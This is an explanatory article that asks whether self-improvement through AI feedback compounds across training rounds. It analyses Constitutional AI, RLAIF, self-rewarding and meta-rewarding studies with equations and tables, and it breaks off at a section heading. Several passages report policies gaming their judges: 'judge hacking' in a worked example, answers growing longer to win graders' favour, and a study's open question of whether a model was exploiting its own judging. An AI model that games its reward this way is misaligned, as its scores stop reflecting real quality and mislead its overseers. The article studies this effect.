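# Whether self-improvement through AI feedback compounds across rounds and domains

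## What AI feedback is and what it would mean for gains to compound

AI feedback is a way of training a language model in which a language model, rather than a person, rates the answers, and the training rewards those rated highly. The rater may be a larger model, a copy of the model in training, or that model itself. A developer can repeat the procedure on the improved model, and if a better model is also a better rater, each round might make the next one more productive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion", made decades before any system could have attempted such self-improvement.

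Whether gains from repeated rounds of AI feedback compound is a narrower question than whether AI systems can speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments. The question is also easily confused because people use "compound" to mean several different things.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The trainer samples several answers to a prompt, scores each one with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The policy is the model being trained, and a round is one pass of generating answers, judging them and updating the policy.

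Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right three times. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average reward is 0.375. A common update rule subtracts that average from each reward, giving +0.625 for right answers and −0.375 for wrong ones, then adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, so the method can only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally.

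The reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for quality, so trainers also charge the policy for drifting away from where it began. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an objective that in simplified notation reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model considered unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. If every new round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the penalty limits each step but puts no limit on the total distance travelled.

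### From human labels to a model's verdicts

The reward originally came from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a preference model or reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. That score serves as the reward. This takes a lot of labels. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method later models followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

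In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced part of that labour with a model's judgments. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm. Their procedure has a supervised stage (steps 1 to 3) and a reinforcement learning stage (steps 4 to 6).

1. Take a model that RLHF has trained to be helpful and nothing else. Show it a prompt that invites a harmful answer, and sample one. The team had 182,831 such prompts; crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest.
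2. Ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. Do this four times per prompt.
3. Fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in so that it stays useful.
4. Sample two answers from the fine-tuned model to each harmful prompt. Present both to a judge, here a separate pretrained model, as a multiple-choice question: which answer better fits a given principle?
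5. Read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" and use them as the label. A verdict of 60 to 40 then counts as a weaker preference than one of 95 to 5.
6. Train a preference model on these 182,831 AI comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and run reinforcement learning against it.

The term RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, comes from steps 4 to 6. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The method used less human input, but people still wrote the principles, many of the prompts and every helpfulness label. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training led the policy to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

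*Constitutional AI* uses the term "self-improvement" in its abstract, but the improved policy never became the judge for another round, so the experiment does not test whether gains compound. The closest it comes to repetition is the chain of four revisions in step 2. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, though on inspection the first revision had usually removed most of the harm.

Later, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) dropped the preference model and had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. In their experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved set of weights).

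A reward can now come from people, a judge, or an external check, which is a test that does not depend on a model's opinion. An external check may compare an answer with a reference answer, run a program against unit tests, or verify a proof with a proof checker. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that dates from late 2024.

Each source of feedback has its own defects. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at less than a cent. He offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but carry little bias, while AI labels have little noise and much bias. This difference matters more than the price when the loop repeats, because noise averages out over many labels, but a second round with the same biased judge will push the policy in the same wrong direction again. External checks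 largely avoid this problem, but many tasks, such as essay writing, have none. Developers partly fill the gap with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt that a judge checks one by one. This is still AI feedback, because a model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Chen and colleagues rank these signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided view of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement gets weaker further down the ranking.

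### Drawing out a skill and adding one

A policy that solved 30 percent of a test before training and 50 percent after has become more useful. It may have acquired a skill, or it may just be more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally, a change researchers call sharpening.

Researchers usually tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem on 5 percent of draws, the chance that at least one of 64 draws succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96 percent. Training that lifts the success rate on a single draw from 5 percent to 50 therefore raises the chance of success at k = 64 only from about 96 percent to nearly 100. If training adds a skill, pass@k should rise at large k too, because the policy now solves problems that the starting model misses however often it tries.

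Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran this test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had to write short programs for transforming text. In each of two rounds, the model generated programs, an exact interpreter threw out the wrong ones, and the model trained on the rest. On the easier set of tasks, the share solved within 8 tries (pass@8) rose from 46 to 53 percent. With 64 tries, however, the starting model solved 68 percent of the tasks and the trained model 61.5 percent. The starting model came out ahead at 64 tries in all four independent training runs, on harder tasks as well. A poor judge cannot explain this result, because the reward came from an external check; training had concentrated the model on fewer solutions.

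The result may not hold for all training of this kind. Strozzi cites ProRL as a counterexample. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every k, and the trained model solved problems that the starting model never solved. Lambert long described training after pretraining as elicitation, the extraction of what a model already contains. His example is an open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same. But he now thinks this view fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models.

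### Saturation, accumulation and compounding

Let the first round bring a gain of $g$ points, and let every later round bring $r$ times the gain of the round before it. After $n$ rounds the total is

$$G_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1)$$

When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $g/(1-r)$. With $g = 10$ and $r = 0.5$, the total stays below 20 points, however many rounds follow. When $r$ equals 1, each round adds the same 10 points. When $r$ exceeds 1, each round adds more than the last.

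| Round | Total gain, r = 0.5 | Total gain, r = 1 | Total gain, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 40 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 131.9 |

Performance accumulates as long as it keeps rising from round to round, however slowly. It saturates when another round brings no measurable gain. On a test with an error of one point, the loop with $r = 0.5$ saturates at round 5. Performance compounds only when each gain makes the next one larger, which requires $r$ above 1. A savings account at 5 percent interest compounds because each year's interest is 1.05 times the last.

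The experiment with text-transforming programs gives measured values for $r$. Averaged over four training runs, the gains on the easier tasks were 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, so $r$ is about 0.26. On the harder tasks the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points, so $r$ is about 0.55. If those ratios held, the total gains would level off near 10 points on the easier tasks and 11 on the harder ones, but two rounds are too few to trust that projection. A trend over two rounds can easily mislead. In one run the gains on the harder tasks seemed to grow, from 3.2 to 3.9 points, but the pattern did not recur when Strozzi repeated the training with different random seeds.

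We have no reason to expect $r$ to stay constant, either. A policy that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries gives the trainer few right answers to reward. As right answers become more common, the gains can speed up for a while, then slow once the policy solves the problem on nearly every try. Gains can therefore grow over the first couple of rounds even when the ceiling is low.

The last cell of the table exposes a problem of measurement. A gain of 131.9 points is impossible on a test that stops at 100 percent, so on such a test even a compounding loop must eventually look as if it were saturating. Log-odds avoid this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their logarithm has no upper limit. Going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 9. Multiplying them by 9 again brings the score to only 98.8 percent. Equal steps in log-odds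 thus show up as 40 points and then about 9. If the second step were half as large again as the first, the score would reach 99.6 percent, and a reader of percentages would see a gain of 40 points followed by one of less than 10 and conclude that the loop was running out. (For the text-transforming programs the conversion changes little, since the scores lie near the middle of the scale: $r$ comes out at about 0.27 and 0.54.)

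Task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, is another scale with no upper limit. If successive rounds take a model from 30 minutes to one hour, two hours and four hours, the gain in minutes doubles each round, so $r$ is 2. If the gains are counted in doublings instead, each round adds exactly one, so $r$ is 1. Anyone claiming that gains compound therefore has to state which scale they are using.

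A test for compounding also has to hold effort fixed, since a second round with ten times the computing power could easily gain more than the first. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) builds this condition into its definition of positive recursive gain. The system must have helped make its successor, and the successor must be better at making improvements, meaning it needs less work for a next step of similar size or makes a bigger step with the same resources.

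*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a mechanism that could push $r$ above 1 in a loop where a slowly updated copy of the model acts as its teacher. A stronger teacher writes better problems for the next round, provides more accurate targets, and catches more of its own errors before they enter the training data. Bai and colleagues provide some older support for the last of these effects, having found that larger models picked the better of two answers more often. But they compared models of different sizes, which is little evidence about successive rounds of one model. The improvement in feedback must also more than offset the decline in gains as the easy problems run out. If better feedback makes a round 20 percent more productive while the remaining problems yield 40 percent less, $r$ is $1.2 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, and the loop converges even though its feedback improved.

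Many writers say gains "compound" when they have shown at most that gains accumulate. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that loops in which a model judges its own output "can facilitate compounding improvements over multiple cycles", but the passage never compares one cycle's gain with the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, treat accumulation and compounding as separate claims that need separate evidence. They note that a loop can accumulate gains without changing the procedure that produces them.

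For forecasters, $r$ determines how much it matters that AI labels are cheap. Human labels cost money and take time to collect, and a loop that runs on a model's verdicts does not have to wait for them. With $r$ at 0.5, this makes little difference, because five rounds already deliver 19.4 of the 20 points available, and a developer who ran a hundred rounds in the same week would gain only 0.6 more. With $r$ at 1.5, on a scale with no upper limit, the tenth round alone would add 384 points, and progress would be limited by computing power or the supply of problems rather than by human labour. We cannot tell which case we are in from the pace of new releases because, as Sunehag points out, progress can accelerate over time even while each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, so long as the people and machines doing that work multiply fast enough.

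## How one round of feedback improves a model

A policy can learn from a judge that has no more knowledge than it does. The judge only has to be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, even if it can't solve the problem itself.

Suppose a policy solves a maths problem on 40 percent of its tries, and the judge accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Of 100 sampled answers, the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 32 of the 50 accepted answers, or 64 percent, are right. If the trainer discards the rejected answers and the policy learns to reproduce the accepted ones exactly, it will solve the problem 64 percent of the time, although nobody supplied the solution.

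Even a very poor judge helps a little if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if 40 percent of a policy's answers are right, a judge that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones gives the wrong verdict on more than half of all the answers, but 43 percent of the answers it accepts are right. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate changes nothing, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate makes the policy worse.

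### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split a round of this kind into four steps.

1. Generate: sample many answers $y$ to each problem $x$ from the policy $\pi$.
2. Judge: give each answer a score $s(x,y)$. In self-improvement the judge is the policy itself, working from a prompt that asks it to check an answer.
3. Reweight: multiply the probability of each answer by a weight $w(s)$ that depends on its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
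4. Distil: train the policy to reproduce the reweighted answers.

Step 3 turns the policy into a new distribution,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, w(s(x,y))}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. In the example above, $w$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones, here 64 − 40 = 24 points. The relative gap compares the gain on each problem with the most the policy could have gained there, and averages over problems. If $a(x)$ is the policy's accuracy on problem $x$ and $a_w(x)$ its accuracy after reweighting, then

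$$\text{relative gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{a_w(x) - a(x)}{1 - a(x)}\right]$$

The example policy gains 24 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is 40 percent. The two measures can move in opposite directions. With the same judge, a policy that is already right 90 percent of the time would rise to 96 percent, so its gap would be smaller, at 6 points, but its relative gap would be larger, at 60 percent.

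Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift fits the same scheme. Take the judge's score as the reward and the current policy as the reference model. For any candidate new policy $\pi'$, on a given problem,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[s] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_w), \qquad w(s) = e^{s/\beta}$$

The equality follows from writing out the divergence on the right and cancelling terms. The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi'$, and the last divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi' = \pi_w$. The best new policy is therefore the old one with every answer reweighted by $e^{s/\beta}$. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones 0, the example policy goes from 40 percent to 51 percent with $\beta = 1$, and to 58 percent with $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, rejected answers lose all their weight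 and the result approaches the 64 percent that filtering gives.

The gap is a potential gain, which the model achieves only to the extent that distillation works. If the trained policy scores 3 points below the reweighted answers, a gap of 24 points yields a gain of 21.

Measuring the gap before training also excludes improvements unrelated to judging. When Song and colleagues trained four of their models on filtered answers, the two smallest became more accurate than the filtered answers because they had learned the answer format that the benchmark's grader expected. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after training would have mistaken this gain for self-improvement.

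### What one round yields in practice

Song and colleagues measured gaps in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. For each problem, the team sampled 128 answers and had the same model judge each answer once. They tried several ways of judging: comparing the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect", asking for a short written justification ending in a yes or no or a score from 1 to 10, and running a knockout tournament between answers.

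The results below are for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The filter kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
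| 72 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

These gaps are about a tenth of the 24 points in the worked example. The judges were lenient, and the most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model whose scores the team plotted. Filtering also has no effect on a problem where all 128 answers are right or all are wrong. Other kinds of verdict did better in some cases, but gaps on this benchmark rarely exceeded 7 points.

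The relative gap grows with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. They describe the growth as monotone, though their table shows a dip at 7 billion parameters. More seriously, the pattern disappeared in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. They expected noisier results there, partly because some recent models have already been through a self-improvement stage. Still, developers mostly apply AI feedback to models that have had some instruction training, so a trend that holds only for base models is of limited use to them.

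Small models gained little or nothing. Song and colleagues report that models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had no positive gap under nearly all kinds of verdict, even though they solved some of the problems. In the detailed figures, however, the smaller Qwen-2 gained 4.6 points with one version of the "Correct" or "Incorrect" prompt, but less than one point whenever it had to justify its verdict in writing. A model seems to need some minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can check its own work.

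The absolute gap, by contrast, hardly changes between 4 and 72 billion parameters. An experiment with mixed pairs suggests why. Larger judges widened the gap when the policy was fixed, while larger policies narrowed it when the judge was fixed, because stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to spot. In self-improvement the policy and judge change together, and on GSM8K the two effects roughly cancelled. Across rounds, a model may therefore get better at judging while its mistakes get harder to spot. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiment compared different models rather than successive rounds of one.

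Better prompting can raise the yield of a round without changing the model's weights, because a single prompt does not elicit all of a model's ability to judge its own answers. Three kinds of verdict, used separately, gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three tests gave a gap of 5.5 points.

### Sudoku and trivia

A task that is easy to check in theory does not help a model improve itself if the model cannot check it. Checking a finished 4-by-4 Sudoku takes far less work than filling one in, but when Song and colleagues gave their models 288 such puzzles, most gained nothing from filtering their answers by their own verdicts. The exceptions were among the largest models. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters by 17 points from 8.8 percent, and that of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion from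 1.7 percent to about 7. But the 70-billion versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 both lost accuracy. The team suspects that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking maths and few of people checking Sudoku grids.

Feedback also failed on trivia questions, but for a different reason. No model gained a full point on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, though the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that checking a proposed answer adds little.

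In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Every model learned to recognise the right answer first, and its ability to state the fact usually caught up later. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

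So a factual gap exists, but only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise and not often enough to recall. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed it because its models had already seen the relevant facts many times. That can be only part of the explanation, because even the best Qwen-2 model got 59 percent of its answers wrong. Many of the facts it got wrong may have been too rare for it even to recognise. Alternatively, the "Correct" or "Incorrect" prompt may have been too crude. The study reports no results from other prompts on these questions.

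The same pattern appears in much newer commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50 percent to 87. But Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering here, and they made up the incorrect scores themselves. A model may accept its own mistakes more often. They also found that the open models, after learning a new answer to replace an old one, gave only the new answer but still accepted both, which is a weakness in any judge of facts.

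### AI labels compared with human labels

Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so the gap in accuracy is undefined for them. Lee and colleagues used people's preferences instead. They trained two copies of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, one on human preference labels and the other on labels from a much larger PaLM 2, then asked people to compare each copy's answers with those of the starting model.

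| Task | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred over the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred over the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless (starting policy 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the two trained policies about equally often on summaries and helpful dialogue. The policy trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness. But the AI judge was far larger than the policy trained on its labels, so these results show that a small model can learn from a larger one, which is less surprising than a model learning from itself.

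Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with a judge of the same size as the policy. This judge agreed with human raters on only 63 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the large judge. People still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 68 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 71 percent obtained with the large judge. We would expect this from the worked example, since training can average many weak verdicts into a useful signal. Judge quality still mattered in a separate comparison of two policies, where the one trained on labels closer to human preferences won significantly more often.

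The same-size judge and the policy were not quite the same model, because only the policy had extra training on summaries. The clearest case of self-improvement is the dialogue experiment mentioned earlier, in which one checkpoint served as both judge and starting policy. People preferred the trained policy 66 percent of the time.

A win rate of 66 percent shows that people preferred the new answers, but not that the model became more capable. Policies trained on human or AI labels tended to write longer answers, which raters may favour. Both kinds of policy kept their advantage after the team corrected for length, but on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither showed a meaningful improvement after that correction.

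### Whether a closed loop can add anything

Self-improvement seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $M$ for a model, and $M'$ for the model after training on answers that $M$ wrote and judged. If nothing else enters the loop, $M'$ depends on the world only through $M$, and the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(W; M') \le I(W; M)$$

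where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has never come across the melting point of some alloy, or anything from which it could work it out, will not discover it by grading its own guesses.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, but it concerns information and ignores the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. A model that multiplies reliably may still rarely find them. It can guess pairs of factors, multiply them, keep the guesses that work and train on those, and it will get better at factoring although it has received no new facts. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory of sharpening on this reply. They argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" which is expensive to reach by ordinary sampling, and that training on self-judged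 answers makes it cheap to reach. (Work on models that set their own problems has a related notion, learnable information, which counts only what a learner with limited computing power can extract.)

Their theory uses the simplest judge, the probability that the model itself assigns to a complete answer. Even this judge can help find a more probable answer than the model's normal output. Suppose answers are two tokens long. The model starts with token A 60 percent of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.30. It starts with B the other 40 percent of the time and then chooses one continuation in nine cases out of ten, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, starts with A and so misses the most probable answer. Sampling ten answers and keeping the most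 probable one finds it almost 99 percent of the time.

Training can then build the result of this search into the weights. With the log-probability as the score, the factor $e^{s/\beta}$ becomes $\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, so the ideal update raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 5, and the best answer's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.55. Huang and colleagues prove that once an answer has more than half the probability, greedy decoding will find it, which makes the search unnecessary. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens. At that length, finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is still easy, and sharpening exploits this difference.

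The theory also implies that a trainer who can only sample answers and look up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows with the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the best answer. If that answer turns up once in a thousand tries, the trainer needs on the order of a thousand samples per problem. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can succeed with fewer samples, but the proof assumes a suitable mathematical structure for the model, and the worked-out case is much simpler than a real language model.

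The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's most probable answer is correct, and the empirical evidence is encouraging but selective. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from several models released in 2024 or earlier, and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary random sampling for every model and task they compared, but did not always beat greedy decoding. They then trained on the chosen answers in four cases. Relative to greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19 percent for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, but by only 2 percent for the same model on GSM8K. The other two gains were 12 and 9 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the team chose cases where selecting the most probable of 50 answers had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

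The method can also make a model worse. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, choosing the most probable answer favored short answers, which score higher because they contain fewer tokens. Those answers skipped the reasoning the model needed to solve the problem. A prompted judge would not have this flaw, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

The reply therefore explains how one round can help, but gives no reason to expect the gains to continue. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the policy that went from 40 to 64 percent now produces only answers that the judge accepts, including the wrong ones it missed, so a second round with the same judge would change nothing. Further gains need a judge that catches more of the remaining errors, a policy that produces new kinds of answers, or information from outside the loop, such as human labels or external checks. When Song and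 colleagues repeated the procedure with the updated model as its own judge, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

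## What happens when the rounds are repeated

In the worked example, one round raised a policy's accuracy from 40 to 64 percent, using a judge that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The gain from a second round depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes again.

### Three judges with the same error rate

The calculation is easiest in odds. If the judge accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, and the policy learns to reproduce exactly what the judge accepts, then the odds $o$ of a right answer change as follows:

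$$o_{t+1} = \frac{a}{b}\, o_t$$

Suppose the judge's errors are random, so that a wrong answer it accepted once is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the next time. Each round then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and accuracy rises from 40 percent to 64, 83 and then 93 percent over three rounds. In log-odds, each round adds the same amount, so $r$ is exactly 1 and the gains do not compound.

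A trainer could make even this progress in a single round by asking the judge for three independent verdicts on each answer and keeping only the answers that pass all three. That would multiply the odds by $(0.8/0.3)^3$ and reach the same 93 percent.

As we saw, a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer leaves the policy stuck at 64 percent. Real judges probably make some errors by chance and some consistently. Suppose one wrong answer in ten has a flaw that the judge never detects, and the judge accepts the other wrong answers at random 22 percent of the time. It still accepts 30 percent of wrong answers in the first round, so that round looks the same as before.

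| Round | Errors by chance | Same errors every time | Some flaws never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 83% | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 93% | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 68% |

In the last column, accuracy rises and then falls. The judge accepts every answer with the unnoticed flaw but randomly rejects a fifth of the right answers in each round, so the flawed answers slowly displace the right ones. The share of answers the judge accepts still rises in every round, which is an early sign of judge hacking.

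All three judges have the same error rates in round 1, so a single round cannot tell us which of these futures to expect.

For gains to compound in log-odds, the ratio $a/b$ has to rise as the model improves. If the judge keeps accepting 80 percent of right answers, an $r$ of 1.5 requires it to accept only 18 percent of wrong answers in the second round and 9 percent in the third. This is difficult because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the judge has already failed to catch.

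### Models that judge their own answers

The judge may improve if the same model is both judge and policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Before the first round, they fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings.

1. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote new prompts.
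2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer out of 5, three times over. The team averaged the scores.
3. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and the model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other without a separate reward model.

The first of the paper's three iterations is fine-tuning on human data, so only two use AI feedback. GPT-4 graded each model by comparing its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

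| Model | Win rate | Judge agrees with human ranking of a pair | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of AI feedback | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The two gains are almost equal in points, so $r$ is about 0.93. In log-odds, $r$ is about 0.69. The second round also used more training pairs than the first (6,942 compared with 3,964), so it might have gained less with the same number of pairs.

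The middle column matters most for compounding. The judge improved although it received no further judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model which gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But the odds that the judge ranks a pair as people do rose only from 3.7 to 4.1 before the second round. If the logarithm of those odds roughly measures a verdict's value, the feedback became about 8 percent more valuable, enough to offset only a small decline elsewhere. Most of the judge's skill came from people, since without the judging examples it agreed with human rankings only 65.1 percent of the time.

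The win rates may overstate the improvement, because answers more than doubled in length and graders tend to favour long answers. But when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, they also found a growing advantage over a baseline trained only on human data. Accuracy on grade-school maths, however, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, expect the effect to saturate in realistic settings, and leave open whether the model was learning to exploit its own judging.

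*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 5,000 prompts per round. The model answers prompts and judges the answers, and in a new third role it compares two of its own verdicts on the same answer and picks the better one. This yields training pairs for judging as well as answering, though the model was trained on judging only in the first two rounds. When several answers had similar scores, the procedure preferred the shortest, which kept the average length near 2,000. For comparison, the researchers ran the earlier self-rewarding method on the same model with the same length control. The win rates below are further corrected for length.

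| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Gain | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47 | | 25.47 | |
| 1 | 26.93 | 1.46 | 27.85 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 3.45 | 32.66 | 4.81 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 4.49 | 35.45 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 0.62 | 39.44 | 3.99 |

The gains from self-rewarding grew for three rounds and then almost disappeared. A researcher who stopped after round 3 could have wrongly reported that gains compound. Converting the scores to log-odds would not have corrected this mistake, because the gains grew on that scale too.

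The meta-rewarding gains show no trend across rounds. The test has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.7 points on each win rate if we treat each comparison as a simple win or loss. The order of the individual gains therefore means little, but the totals are more reliable. Over four rounds, the model with the trained judge gained 14 points and had not visibly levelled off, while the other gained 10. This is the best evidence in this group that gains accumulate over several rounds, though the grader was again a GPT-4 model.

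Results on maths problems are less favourable. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, and the gap closed within two or three rounds. It closed at a similar rate in all four, so the larger models did not get more useful rounds out of the procedure. The researchers saw the same saturation on the harder MATH problems.

How long the gap lasted depended on the form of the verdict. It lasted a few rounds when the judge wrote a justification and ended with yes or no. When the team used the probability of the word "Correct" instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was gone after one round. That kind of verdict immediately pushes the accuracy on each problem towards 0 or 100 percent, so filtering a second time changes little.

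Pass@k rose over the rounds at small k but fell at large k. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge rejects right answers that are rare, so the model's answers become less varied and, on some problems, it settles on a wrong one. This resembles the judge in the worked example that makes the same errors every time. The updated model became the judge after every round, so it could in principle have caught its predecessor's errors, but it evidently caught very few.

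Chat gains last for four rounds, while maths gains stop after two or three. A plausible reason is that a grader of chat answers also rewards tone, structure and completeness, so a model can raise its score in many ways without becoming more accurate. The drop in maths accuracy in the Self-Rewarding experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### Rounds with an answer key

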